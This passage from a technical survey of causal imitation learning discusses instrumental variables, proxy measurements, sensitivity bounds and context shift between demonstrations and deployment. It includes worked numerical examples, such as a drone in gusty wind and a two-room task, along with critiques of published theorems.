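The expert's choice of route does not depend on the wind. An imitator that follows the compass takes the exposed route more often when the wind is blowing, which is when that route fails. The loss is small at first and grows as the wind picks up.

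Tagor and colleagues use this example to examine whether a robust training method could replace the diagram. Many such methods give more weight to situations that are rare in the demonstrations. But following the compass is the most accurate prediction of the expert's action in every situation, so no reweighting changes the result. A longer memory wouldn't help by itself, because nothing in the training objective would discourage the imitator from using the compass.

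The mazes are harder than this example because the ant's hidden orientation affects both the expert's movements and what happens next. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the full condition for imitation. No theorem guaranteed the success rates in the mazes. In practice, the diagram was useful mainly for deciding to ignore one sensor.

### Where the diagram comes from

The main objection to all of these methods is that they require a known causal diagram. Researchers can read the diagram off their own code in a simulator, but they can't do that for a hospital. Tagor and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that a single missing arrow, for instance from a hidden variable to the action, can lead to the wrong inputs and a biased policy. They gave all their causal imitators a correct diagram, so their tests don't show how much an error in it would harm the results.

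Recorded data can show that a diagram is wrong, for example when two recorded variables are correlated but the diagram implies that they are independent. But the data cannot confirm that a variable has no arrow into an unrecorded reward. In the coin example, the demonstrations would look the same if the coin had no influence on the reward.

Kumor and colleagues reply that the requirement is fundamental, because an agent that acts in an environment with hidden variables must get the missing knowledge from somewhere. The impossibility theorem for fully confounded tasks supports them, since it rules out a guarantee based on demonstrations alone. This is a good argument that some assumption is needed, but it doesn't justify trusting a particular diagram.

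A better defence is that drawing a diagram requires relatively little knowledge. Its author has to decide only whether an influence might exist, not how large it is, and when in doubt can draw the arrow. An unnecessary arrow never creates a false guarantee, because the larger diagram still allows every environment that the smaller one allowed. But each extra arrow makes the criterion harder to satisfy, and a diagram with every possible arrow has no admissible sets. The imitator then has to fall back on the worst-case methods, which need no such diagram.

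Learning the diagram from data would be more convenient, but Tagor and colleagues describe combining such learning with imitation as an open problem. A more modest goal is to find one useful variable instead of the whole diagram. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives a test that uses the recordings to check whether a variable is a valid instrument, meaning it is related to the expert's inputs but not to the hidden confounder.

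## Instruments, proxies and limits on the strength of confounding

An instrument helps when something unrecorded disturbs the expert's actions in ways the expert didn't intend. Suppose a pilot flies a drone along a straight line on a gusty day. The recordings contain the drone's sideways position s and its sideways movement a, which is the pilot's correction plus the push of the wind. A gust that lasts two steps moves the drone left, then pushes it left again at the next step. The pilot's corrections therefore look smaller in the recordings than they are, and an imitator that copies the recorded movements will drift.

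Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, describe such recordings by

aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + eₜ + eₜ₋₁

where π_E(s) is the correction the pilot intends and eₜ is a fresh gust at each step. The letter e stands for noise that nobody acts on, while u remains a variable that the expert sees and uses. The confounding here is between the state and the action, since eₜ₋₁ has already shifted sₜ and also enters aₜ. Cloning learns the average recorded action at s. The imitator needs the action the pilot would intend if somebody placed the drone at s.

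### Past states as instruments

An instrument is a recorded variable that is related to the state, unrelated to the noise, and affects the action only through the state. The previous state sₜ₋₁ qualifies because the drone reached it before the gusts eₜ₋₁ and eₜ. The pilot's policy therefore satisfies

E[ aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁ ] = 0

This is a conditional moment restriction: the policy's average error has to be zero for every value of the instrument.

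Suppose the pilot corrects half of the offset at each step, so π_E(s) = −0.5s, and the gusts have variance 1. The position then has variance 4 and a covariance of 1 with the current noise. Cloning learns a coefficient of −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25, half the right correction. The instrumental estimate is the covariance of aₜ with sₜ₋₁ (−1.5) divided by the covariance of sₜ with sₜ₋₁ (3), which gives the correct value of −0.5. In the same wind, the clone's mean squared distance from the line is 8, compared with the pilot's 4.

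Swamy and colleagues turn the restriction into a game, which they call ResiduIL:

min over π, max over f of E[ 2(aₜ − π(sₜ)) f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)² ]

The adversary f predicts the imitator's error from the previous state. Its best prediction is the average error given that state, and the objective then equals the mean square of this average. The adversary can predict an error of −0.19sₜ₋₁ for the clone above, but it cannot predict the errors that remain under the pilot's own policy, because they come from later gusts. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, which needs trajectories from the imitator, this adversary needs only the recordings.

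Their other algorithm, DoubIL, clones the expert, uses a simulator to generate a new sₜ from each recorded sₜ₋₁, and fits the recorded action to the simulated state, whose gusts are unrelated to the recorded ones. The fit has to average the policy's predicted action over the simulated gusts before comparing it with the recorded action. Fitting to single noisy draws, as the published pseudocode appears to do, would give −0.28 in the drone example.

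On three simulated control tasks, both algorithms came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert's return on the two running robots. The difference between the cloned policy and the instrument-based one estimates the average noise at each state, so a large difference suggests that the recordings contain such noise.

All of this assumes that the expert ignored the wind. If the expert felt each gust and steered into it, as in the windy bridge example, the algorithm treats the steering as noise and averages it out. The resulting policy steers close to straight ahead, which doesn't counter a gust from either side.

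### Noise together with private knowledge

Shao and colleagues allow for both at once. In their model,

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

where u may affect rewards and transitions, while e may disturb the state but not the reward directly. They assume that e has mean zero and simply adds to the action, and that noise terms k steps apart are independent. The number k is the noise horizon.

Since the imitator cannot see u, they aim for the expert's average intended action given the history hₜ, meaning all states and actions up to sₜ:

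π_h(hₜ) = E[ π_E(sₜ, uₜ) | hₜ ]

Cloning with a memory misses this target, because past actions also contain information about the current noise. It learns π_h(hₜ) + E[eₜ | hₜ]. The history up to k steps ago says nothing about eₜ, so averaging over everything since then removes the unwanted term:

E[ aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ ] = 0

Their algorithm, DML-IL (short for double machine learning for imitation learning), has two stages:

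1. Fit a model that generates the next k steps from hₜ₋ₖ.
2. Generate histories from this model and fit a neural network that predicts the action from them.

A variant splits the data so that the policy never trains on histories generated by a model fitted to the same recordings. Stage 2 must draw the action independently of the generated history, or the correlation with the noise returns. The pseudocode does not specify this independence.

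For a deterministic expert and episodes of N steps, they bound the loss by

expert's return − imitator's return ≤ N² (c κ ε + 2δ)

- ε is the error left in the moment restriction after training.
- κ measures how weak the instrument is. It is the largest ratio, over the policies considered, of a policy's true distance from the expert to its error in the restriction.
- c measures how much a small change in the intended action changes the distribution of the noisy one. For standard normal noise it is 1/2.
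- δ measures how much the history leaves undetermined about u.

When δ = 0, this bound reduces to that of Swamy and colleagues. Otherwise it is of little use for long episodes. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is 500, no loss can exceed 500, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.001.

A more serious problem with κ is that it can be infinite. Because hₜ contains hₜ₋ₖ, a policy may ignore the last k steps and output E[aₜ | hₜ₋ₖ]. This policy satisfies the restriction exactly, so its error is zero, and dividing by that error makes κ infinite. The policy is generally not π_h, so the restriction does not determine π_h uniquely, although Shao and colleagues say that it does. Because κ measures distance from the expert, π_h itself also makes κ infinite when what the expert intended cannot be fully inferred from the history. The theorem gives a finite bound only if the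 designer chooses a policy class that excludes such policies.

The tests are more encouraging than the theorem. Shao and colleagues used three robots (an ant, a half cheetah and a hopper) in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each had to run at a target speed that varied during the episode and that only the expert saw. They rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed so that the history would contain a clue to it. Trained on 40 recordings of 500 steps each, DML-IL earned the highest reward of the imitators on all three robots. ResiduIL, which removed the noise but ignored the target speed, earned less, and cloning failed both with and without a memory.

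The paper shows those results only as charts. Shao and colleagues also tried DeepGMM, an adversarial way of solving the same restriction, on the ant. It did only slightly better than cloning, and they suspect the cause is the kind of instability seen in generative adversarial networks.

### How far back the instrument must lie

The printed numbers come from a test in which the true noise horizon was 10 but DML-IL received a smaller one. A reward of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 1 to the expert without noise:

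| Horizon given to DML-IL | Half cheetah | Airline ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The standard deviations for the half cheetah are between 0.1 and 0.3, so its first three rows are practically equal, and the collapse below 6 is much larger than the differences between them. A horizon that is slightly too short can do little harm on one task and a lot on another.

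In the drone example, if each gust affects three movements instead of two, the previous state contains part of the current noise. Cloning then learns −0.16, using the previous state as an instrument gives −0.34, and using the state two steps back gives the correct −0.5.

Much older states are valid instruments, but they predict the current state poorly, so small errors in the estimated restriction become huge errors in the policy. With two-step gusts and policies proportional to s, κ is 1.3 for the previous state, 2.7 for the one before it and about 680 for the state ten steps back.

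Zeng and colleagues use the data to choose the instrument. Their method tries past states one at a time, starting with the most recent. For each, it fits a policy with that state as the instrument and tests whether the leftover errors are statistically independent of the state. It keeps the first state that passes, then trains with versions of DoubIL or ResiduIL. With enough recordings, the method picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time on the lunar lander task and about 90% of the time on the two running robots.

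They also prove that the test is powerless when all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian. The fitting step makes the errors uncorrelated with the candidate instrument, which for Gaussian variables implies independence, so an invalid instrument passes. With Gaussian three-step gusts, the method would accept the drone's previous state and return −0.34.

No past state works as an instrument when the wind is steady. If the wind blows with the same force w throughout the flight, the drone settles at an offset of 2w, where the pilot's correction cancels the push. The recorded movement is then zero everywhere. Cloning and the instrument methods therefore both estimate the pilot's correction as zero, and a drone flown that way drifts off without limit.

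The assumption that noise adds to the action can also fail, for instance when worn brakes weaken every braking command by a varying percentage. The methods then return a policy that fits the averages but mixes the driver's intentions with the state of the brakes. For this reason, Shao and colleagues warn against using their method in healthcare.

### Noisy measurements of the hidden variable

Sometimes the recordings contain a poor measurement of what the expert knew. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* treats such a measurement as a proxy. In its setting, the expert acts on the current state and the previous value of u, such as how slippery the road felt a moment ago. The learner has a sensor reading m of that value, such as wheel slip.

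The paper's target is a policy that depends on s alone. In each state, it takes the action the expert would choose most often if somebody set the state to s and left u at its usual distribution. Two imperfect sources of information about u, the sensor and the previous state, identify this policy under the following conditions:

- Given u, the sensor reading does not depend on the current or previous state.
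- Given u and the current state, the previous state tells us nothing more about the action.
- Every value of u can occur with every state.
- The sensor and the previous state each take at least as many values as u, and the sensor's readings vary enough with the previous state to tell those values apart.

For a finite number of values, the last condition makes a matrix of sensor frequencies invertible, and one can solve for the action probabilities.

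Suppose roads are slippery 30% of the time and the sensor is right 80% of the time, so it reports slip on 38% of all occasions. When the car ahead is close, the expert brakes gently on slippery roads and hard on dry ones. The recordings for this state show:

| Previous state | Sensor reports slip | Expert brakes gently |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead was far away | 50% | 50% |
| Car ahead was close | 74% | 90% |

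With two values of u, inverting the matrix is the same as drawing a straight line through these two points. Extending the line to a sensor rate of 38% gives gentle braking 30% of the time, which is the true share of slippery roads. The target policy therefore brakes hard.

For continuous states, the paper's algorithm, CausIL, looks for a bridge function b(m,s), which converts sensor readings into action probabilities. It estimates one for each action by solving

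min over b, max over q of E[ (1ₐ − b(m,s)) q(s⁻,s) − q(s⁻,s)² ]

plus penalties that keep both functions smooth. Here 1ₐ is 1 if the expert took action a and 0 otherwise, and s⁻ is the previous state. As in ResiduIL, an adversary looks for predictable errors. Both functions come from a class for which the game has a closed-form solution, so this adversarial method needs no alternating training. Averaging b over all sensor readings gives the action's probability. In the braking example b is 4/3 when the sensor reports slip and −1/3 when it doesn't, and the average is 0.38 × 4/3 − 0.62 × 1/3 = 0.30.

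Whether this is the right target depends on where the policy will run. If both rows of the table are equally common, the expert brakes gently 70% of the time in this state, because close following and slippery roads go together. A cloned policy would brake gently and so agree with the expert 70% of the time, while the target policy would agree only 30% of the time. The advantage of the target policy is that it stays the same when somebody replaces the sensor, or when traffic changes but the share of slippery roads does not. However, it has no guarantee on the return. For the doctor who gives treatment A to the 60% of patients who do slightly better on it, the target policy gives everybody A, although B would be better on average.

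The method fails if the sensor behaves differently in different states. Suppose spray from the car ahead raises the false-alarm rate from 20% to 25% in this state, but the state is so rare that the overall rate stays at 38%. The formula then returns 24% instead of 30%, which is wrong but plausible. At a false-alarm rate of 40% it returns −5%, which is clearly wrong.

The main test used real intensive care records of heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs, with blood lactate as the hidden variable. The records contain no treatment decisions, so the test used simulated expert actions and simulated noisy lactate readings. CausIL predicted the simulated actions better than cloning did when the patient population or the measurement error changed. The test did not measure how well the policy would treat patients.

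### Limiting how much the expert relied on the hidden variable

A third approach keeps the worst-case bounds but rules out extreme confounding. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, limit how much knowledge of u can change the odds that the expert takes an action:

1/Γ ≤ [ P(a|s,u) / (1 − P(a|s,u)) ] ÷ [ P(a|s) / (1 − P(a|s)) ] ≤ Γ

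If Γ is 1, the hidden variable has no effect on the expert's choice. As Γ grows without limit, the bounds approach Manski's. If the expert takes an action 70% of the time overall, then with Γ = 1.25 the share for any given value of u is between 65% and 74%. With Γ = 5, the range is 32% to 92%.

The narrower bounds on R follow in three steps:

1. R weights each value of u by P(u), and R̃ weights it by P(u|s,a). By Bayes' rule, the first weight divided by the second is P(a|s)/P(a|s,u).
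2. The limit on the odds keeps this ratio between P(a|s) + (1 − P(a|s))/Γ and P(a|s) + (1 − P(a|s))Γ.
3. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, R is therefore at least [P(a|s) + (1 − P(a|s))/Γ] R̃. Applying the same argument to 1 − R gives an upper limit.

The width of the interval falls from 1 − P(a|s) to at most (1 − P(a|s))(1 − 1/Γ). The upper end of the ratio in step 2 sometimes narrows it further. For the two actions used earlier to illustrate Manski's bounds, the possible values of R are:

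| Γ | Common action (70% of choices, R̃ = 0.6) | Rare action (30% of choices, R̃ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.46 to 0.70 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| No limit | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.85 |

If Γ is at most 1.25, the common action is certain to be at least as good as the rare one, and always taking it is certain to earn at least the expert's 0.57. The true Γ can't be estimated from the data, so the useful result is this threshold. Someone who knows the task can then judge whether the expert's private information could have pushed Γ above 1.25.

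The possible error grows with the number of decisions. A standard method for evaluating one policy from records of another reweights each episode by a product of ratios, one per decision. With Γ = 1.5 and two equally common actions, each ratio can be wrong by a factor of 0.83 to 1.25, so the product over ten decisions can be wrong by a factor of 0.16 to 9.3.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, use a related limit from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. It compares the odds of an action under two values of u, rather than the odds under one value with the average. They find that even slight confounding at every decision can badly bias an evaluation. They get useful bounds by assuming that confounding affects only one decision. For example, staff may rely on unrecorded impressions when deciding whether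 to give antibiotics to a patient arriving with suspected sepsis, but follow a protocol afterwards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, in the 2020 paper's medical simulations, the bounds stopped being informative near Γ = 1.5 when every decision was confounded, but could still support a choice between policies at Γ above 5 when only one was. If staff also use unrecorded impressions later on, the one-decision bounds are too narrow and may lead to choosing the wrong policy.

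Kallus and Zhou avoid the exponential growth by assuming that past actions don't influence the hidden variable, which holds if u is redrawn at every step. Under this assumption, their bounds on a policy's long-run return are the tightest possible, though hard to compute exactly. The assumption fails for a patient whose unrecorded frailty worsens with each harsh treatment, and the true return may then lie outside the bounds.

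### Could GAIL use such a limit?

No published version of GAIL appears to include a per-step limit of this kind. Existing methods that use such limits mostly evaluate or improve policies from recorded outcomes, which an imitator lacks. For example, *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) learns treatment policies that remain safe if confounding is no stronger than a chosen Γ. In a case study with data from the Women's Health Initiative, this method could improve on the baseline policy where ordinary learning from the confounded records caused harm.

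The change to the training loop would be small. The narrower lower bound suggests replacing CAIL-R's weight, P(a|s), with

P(a|s) + (1 − P(a|s))/Γ

With Γ = 1 this is plain GAIL, and as Γ grows it becomes CAIL-R. When only the reward is confounded, the same bound implies that an imitator that matches the expert's occupancy exactly loses at most a fraction 1 − 1/Γ of what it could lose without the limit, which is a third for Γ = 1.5. These formulas follow from the odds limit, but nobody seems to have tested an imitator trained this way. It would also have the same mismatch between training objective and guarantee as CAIL-R.

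Even a large finite Γ is a strong assumption, because it implies that the expert sometimes takes each recorded action under every value of u. So if an outcome never followed an action in the recordings, the assumption implies that it never can. The expert on the windy bridge always steers into the gust and never crashes, but no finite Γ allows an expert this consistent. A designer who assumed Γ = 100 would therefore wrongly conclude that the imitator cannot crash, when it crashes half the time.

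Tennenholtz and colleagues come closest to such a limit in published work on imitation. In an appendix, they sketch a limit on how far the distribution of a context may shift after training. They suggest enforcing it by adding noise to the expert's occupancy before matching, and leave the analysis to future work.

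## Context missing from the demonstrations but visible to the imitator

Sometimes u is missing only from the recordings, and the imitator can see it when acting. For example, a hospital may remove patient details from its archive for privacy, or an online shop may start tracking a customer attribute only after collecting the demonstrations.

Tennenholtz and colleagues model this situation. Here u is a context, fixed for the whole episode, and may affect the start state, the transitions and the reward. The expert saw u and acted optimally, but the demonstrations contain only states and actions. The imitator can practise in the real environment, at first without rewards, and it sees u there, so its policy has the form π(a|s,u). (*Sequence Model Imitation Learning* (2022) is one of several papers on the harder case in which the imitator never sees the context.)

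In the coin example, the expert earned a perfect score of 1 by always picking the opposite of a coin, u, that the recordings omit. An imitator that sees u could also earn 1, and it needs only to know whether the expert opposed the coin or copied it. The recordings don't show this, because they would contain both actions equally often in either case.

### Policies with the same average occupancy

Write P_E(u) for the share of context u in the demonstrations and P(u) for its share online, meaning in the environment where the imitator acts. Occupancies and returns in this section are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that occupancies add up to 1. The ambiguity set contains every deterministic policy π that satisfies

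Σᵤ P(u) ρ_π(s,a|u) = Σᵤ P_E(u) ρ_E(s,a|u) for all s and a

where ρ_π(s,a|u) is the occupancy within context u. The imitator could compute the left side separately for each context, but it knows the right side only as an average.

Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate the set with three states, which one can picture as a hallway, a north room and a south room. The agent starts in the hallway and goes to one of the rooms, where it stays. The context determines which room has the reward, and each room has it in half of all episodes. The expert always goes to the room with the reward, so its average occupancy is (1 − γ)/2 for each of the two moves out of the hallway and γ/2 for each room.

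A policy that always goes to the wrong room has the same average occupancy as the demonstrations but earns no reward. Unlimited practice doesn't help, because a reward function with the two rooms swapped fits the demonstrations just as well.

Theorem 1 generalises the example for the case where the mix of contexts stays the same (P = P_E). For any policy π₀ in the ambiguity set, there is a reward that equals 1 when the agent takes the action π₀ selects and 0 otherwise. Under this reward π₀ is optimal, and the expert's policy is not, unless the two differ only in situations that never arise. Since the imitator knows nothing about the reward, it cannot rule out any member of the set.

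The proposed compromise is the mean policy, which draws a member of the set at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If a share α of the members are optimal, then

return of the mean policy ≥ α · (best possible return) + (1 − α) · (return of the worst member)

The guarantee can be very weak. Suppose there are four equally common contexts and four actions, and a different action is right in each context. Every one-to-one pairing of contexts with actions matches the demonstrations. That makes 24 policies, only one of which is correct, so the bound is 1/24. The mean policy succeeds a quarter of the time, which is above the bound but no better than choosing actions at random.

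Tennenholtz and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the members of the set one by one. Each round trains a policy to match the expert's average occupancy while differing as much as possible from the members already found, and the search stops when a policy repeats. They prove that this finds the whole set if the weight on differing is small enough. With ten contexts and ten actions, though, the set in the pairing example has more than 3.6 million members.

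Fewer policies match the demonstrations when the reward is in one room more often than the other. If it is in the north room in 70% of episodes, both in the demonstrations and online, the policy that always picks the wrong room goes north only 30% of the time, so it no longer matches. The correct policy is then the only deterministic one that does.

GAIL, however, allows stochastic policies. An imitator that ignores the context and goes north 70% of the time also matches the demonstrations, but it finds the reward in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of episodes. GAIL's entropy term favours this policy because it is the most random of those that go north 70% of the time on average across contexts, so the imitator can learn to ignore context that it observes and needs.

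### When the mix of contexts changes

Matching the expert becomes more dangerous when contexts occur at different rates online than in the demonstrations. Suppose the reward was in the north room in 70% of the demonstrations but is there in only 30% of the imitator's episodes. The expert went north 70% of the time. The only deterministic policy that matches this rate online goes north exactly when the reward is in the south room, so it always fails. Randomised policies can match the rate and succeed in up to 60% of episodes, while the one that ignores the context succeeds in 42%.

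Giving more weight to some recorded situations would not help, just as it did not help in the compass example from Tagor and colleagues, because P(a|s) is an average over contexts and the hallway is the only situation in which the expert makes a choice.

An imitator that knew both P and P_E could take the change into account. Theorem 2 says what happens when P_E and the reward are both unknown. It assumes that the context does not affect the transitions and that there are at least as many contexts as actions. Then there are two policies such that:

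- each produces the same demonstrations as the other, given a suitable mix of contexts;
- each is optimal under some reward function;
- each earns the lowest possible return under the reward function that makes the other optimal.

In the proof, one policy takes action 1 in context 1, action 2 in context 2 and so on, while the other shifts every pairing by one place. Adjusting how often each context occurs gives both policies the same action frequencies. Each policy has a reward function that gives 1 for its choices and 0 for all others. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this catastrophic imitation because an imitator that picks the wrong policy gets the lowest possible reward.

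The proof covers only single-state tasks. The argument extends to more states when transitions don't depend on the context, because relabelling the contexts then changes nothing else. But the start state must not depend on the context either, which the theorem does not state. If each context had its own start state and the agent never left it, the demonstrations would show which actions belonged to which context.

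The failure also occurs in a larger task, a recommender system simulated with the RecSim software. Simulated users choose from lists of ten documents, and the context is 20 features of the user. In the demonstrations, the first feature averages about 0.27 and the last about 0.71, with the others in between. A parameter β shifts the online users from this distribution (β = 0) to its reverse (β = 1), in which the first feature averages about 0.71 and the last about 0.27.

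The imitator had 100 expert trajectories and no rewards. Without a shift (β = 0), it reached the optimal score. Its score fell as β rose, and at β = 1 it learned what Tennenholtz and colleagues call a catastrophic policy, even though the imitation objective indicated near-optimal performance. This is the same failure as in the two-room example, with mirrored shares. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that the user distributions were not necessarily realistic. Theorem 1 also doesn't guarantee the good result at β = 0, so that result is probably due in part to the uneven features, which rule out many of the wrong pairings.

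### Rewards that do not depend on the context

If the context affects the transitions but not the reward, Tennenholtz and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They show in Theorem 3 that every policy in the ambiguity set is then optimal, as long as every context that occurs online also occurs in the demonstrations, no matter how much the contexts' shares differ between the two.

This is false as stated. Suppose an agent can walk through a door to a goal or turn back into a dead end. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, in every context. The door is open in contexts A and B and locked in context C, where the expert doesn't try it:

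| Context | Share in the demonstrations | Share online | Expert | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (open) | 0.25 | 0.5 | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| B (open) | 0.25 | 0.4 | Reaches the goal | Turns back |
| C (locked) | 0.5 | 0.1 | Turns back | Turns back |

The expert reached the goal in half of the demonstrations and turned back in the other half. The imitator's episodes split the same way, so the two average occupancies are identical and the imitator's policy is in the ambiguity set. But the imitator turns back in context B for no reason. The best policy would reach the goal in 90% of online episodes.

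The published proof has two steps, and the error lies between them:

1. Since the reward does not depend on the context, equal occupancies give equal returns. The imitator's return online therefore equals the expert's return in the demonstrations, which is the highest possible return for the demonstrations' mix of contexts.
2. A policy that is optimal for the demonstrations' mix is optimal in each context separately, so it is also optimal for any other mix of the same contexts.

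Both statements are true, but the second applies only to a policy that would be optimal under the demonstrations' mix. The first step doesn't establish that the imitator's policy would be, because it compares the imitator's return under one mix with the expert's under another. Under the demonstrations' mix, the imitator in the table would reach the goal in only 25% of episodes, half as often as the expert.

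In the abstract of the conference version (ICLR 2022), Tennenholtz and colleagues still report "possibility and impossibility results" for arbitrary shifts, but the possibility result needs a further condition. The first step does prove that an imitator whose average occupancy matches the expert's earns exactly the same reward online as the expert earned in the demonstrations. This holds for random policies too, and the expert doesn't have to be optimal.

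If the expert was optimal, one can also work out how much the imitator may be missing. Let v*(u) be the best possible return in context u. Then

best possible return online − imitator's return = Σᵤ [ P(u) − P_E(u) ] v*(u)

This formula follows from the valid first step but does not appear in the paper. In the table, v* is 1 in A and B and 0 in C, so the loss is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4, the difference between 0.9 and 0.5. If the shares don't change, or if the best possible return is the same in every context, the loss is zero, so Theorem 3 is correct. If the online contexts are harder on average than those in the demonstrations, the formula gives a negative loss, which is impossible, so no policy can match the expert and the ambiguity set is empty.

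Reasoning about the expert's motives would work better here than occupancy matching. The expert could have turned back in every context, but it went to the goal in half the episodes. If the reward depends only on the state, the goal must be at least as good as the dead end. An imitator that has learned from practice when the door is open could therefore go to the goal whenever possible, and reach it 90% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning in its original sense makes this kind of inference, but occupancy matching does not.

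The experiment that Tennenholtz and colleagues use to support Theorem 3 doesn't test the faulty step. An agent on a 15 × 15 grid of four rooms gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting a mine. The demonstrations leave out the layout of the walls, which affects movement but not reward. The imitator did about equally well whether or not the distribution of layouts changed. If the goal was reachable under every layout, as is usual in such grids, the best possible return hardly varied between contexts, and the formula also predicts almost no loss. A more informative test would include some layouts that block the way to the goal.

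**Rewards that depend slightly on the context.** Theorem 6 relaxes the assumption. Suppose there is a context-free reward function r₀(s,a) such that the true reward in context u never differs from it by more than ε(u). The theorem says that a policy in the ambiguity set falls short of the optimum by at most

(average of ε under P) + (average of ε under P_E)

With ε = 0, this is Theorem 3, so the door example refutes it too. The proof makes the same substitution. It starts with the optimal policy's online return but calculates that return under the demonstrations' mix in the last step.

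The bound holds for the shortfall from the expert's return in the demonstrations. Bounding the shortfall from the best return online requires adding the sum Σᵤ [P(u) − P_E(u)] v*(u) from the formula above.

If the mix of contexts doesn't change, the extra sum is zero and the bound is twice the average ε. This bound can't be improved in general. In the two-room example with equal shares, the closest context-free reward is 1/2 for each room, so ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1. The policy that always picks the wrong room also loses 1. If the wrong room gave a reward of 0.9 instead of 0, ε would be 0.05 and that policy would lose 0.1.

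### Limiting the shift

Theorem 2 allows the mix of contexts to change without limit. In an appendix, Tennenholtz and colleagues instead assume that the odds of each context change by at most a factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [ P(u) / (1 − P(u)) ] ÷ [ P_E(u) / (1 − P_E(u)) ] ≤ Γ

This limit has the same form as Kallus and Zhou's in the previous section, but it restricts how much the distribution of u changes, while theirs restricts how much the expert's choices depend on u.

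The limit can be enough to identify the right policy. Suppose the expert went to the north room in 70% of the demonstrations, and the imitator sees context 1 70% of the time online. Either the expert went north in context 1, which also made up 70% of the demonstrations, or it went north in context 2, and context 1 made up only 30%. Under the second explanation, the odds of context 1 rose from 3:7 to 7:3, a factor of 5.4. Anyone confident that Γ is below 5.4 can rule it out.

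The published method uses the limit less effectively. By Theorem 5, the expert's policy, run online, has an average occupancy within Γ − 1 of that in the demonstrations for every state and action. The imitator should therefore consider all policies within that tolerance. Occupancies lie between 0 and 1, so the tolerance excludes no policies once Γ exceeds 2. In the two-room example with γ close to 1, the tolerance excludes the wrong policy only if Γ is at most 1.4.

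The same assumption gives a tighter tolerance. The odds limit keeps P(u)/P_E(u) between 1/Γ and Γ, and since both sets of shares sum to 1, the total share that moves between contexts is at most (Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1). No average occupancy can change by more than this. For Γ = 1.5 the tolerance falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and for Γ = 2 from 1 to 1/3. The tighter tolerance rules out the wrong policy in the two-room example up to a Γ of about 2.3.

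By the formula for context-free rewards, an imitator that matches an optimal expert loses at most the same fraction, (Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1), of the difference between the best returns in the easiest and hardest contexts. In the door example, the odds of context C fall from 1:1 to 1:9, so Γ has to be at least 9. With Γ = 9, the limit is 0.8, twice the actual loss.

When the context affects the transitions, the imitator might also be able to label the demonstrations. It knows from practice how the environment behaves in each context, so it can estimate which context a recorded trajectory came from. Suppose there are two contexts, and a trajectory favours the first by odds of 19 to 1 if each context is as common as it is online. If Γ is 1.5, the odds are still at least 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%, when each context is as common as it is in the demonstrations. Tennenholtz and colleagues sketch this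 idea and leave it to future work.

### Correcting the shift when rewards are available

If the imitator also receives rewards online, it can find a good policy by ordinary reinforcement learning without the demonstrations, though they may still speed up the search. A natural approach is to maximise the return minus λ times the distance between the imitator's occupancy and the expert's, where λ sets how much the demonstrations count.

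After a shift, this penalty works against the reward. In the two-room example, suppose the shares are 70:30 in the demonstrations and 30:70 online, and distance is half the total absolute difference between how often the expert and the imitator visit each room. The correct policy always succeeds but is at a distance of 0.4, while the best policy at distance 0 succeeds 60% of the time. If λ is greater than 1, the imitator does better on the combined objective by matching the expert's visit frequencies, even though it succeeds less often.

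Corrective trajectory sampling removes this conflict by reweighting the demonstrations. Each recorded trajectory comes from a single context, so giving more weight to some trajectories changes the mix of contexts even though nobody knows which context each one belongs to. The objective becomes

max over π of { return of π − λ · min over w of D( ρ_π , Σᵢ wᵢ ρᵢ ) }

where ρᵢ is the occupancy of the i-th demonstration, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and D is the chosen measure of distance.

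If there are enough demonstrations of every context that occurs online, they can be weighted to match the online mix of contexts. The optimal policy then has no penalty, and no other policy has a higher return, so it solves the problem for any positive λ. In the door example, a weight of 0.9 on the trajectories that reached the goal and 0.1 on the rest matches the policy that goes through the door whenever it is open.

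Without rewards, the correction cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. In the two-room example, the weights can match a policy that always finds the reward, one that never does, and one that always goes north, so the distance is 0 for all three. The demonstrations then show only that the agent should enter a room, and the agent needs rewards to learn which one.

Under Theorem 4, an iterative version gets within ε of the optimum after a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, provided that the reinforcement learning step in each round is accurate enough. Halving the error therefore takes up to 16 times as many samples. The theorem does not show that demonstrations make learning faster than using rewards alone, although that is the reason for using them. Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments instead.

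Their main tests use Assistive Gym, a simulator in which a robot helps a disabled person with feeding, drinking, dressing or bathing. The context includes the patient's sex, size, type of impairment and preferences about how the robot touches them. In one of the shifted populations, the share of men rises from 30% to 80% and the share of patients with a tremor from 20% to 70%. The patient in each demonstration comes from a shifted population with probability β, and from the default one otherwise. This keeps every type of patient in the default population in the data, as the method requires.

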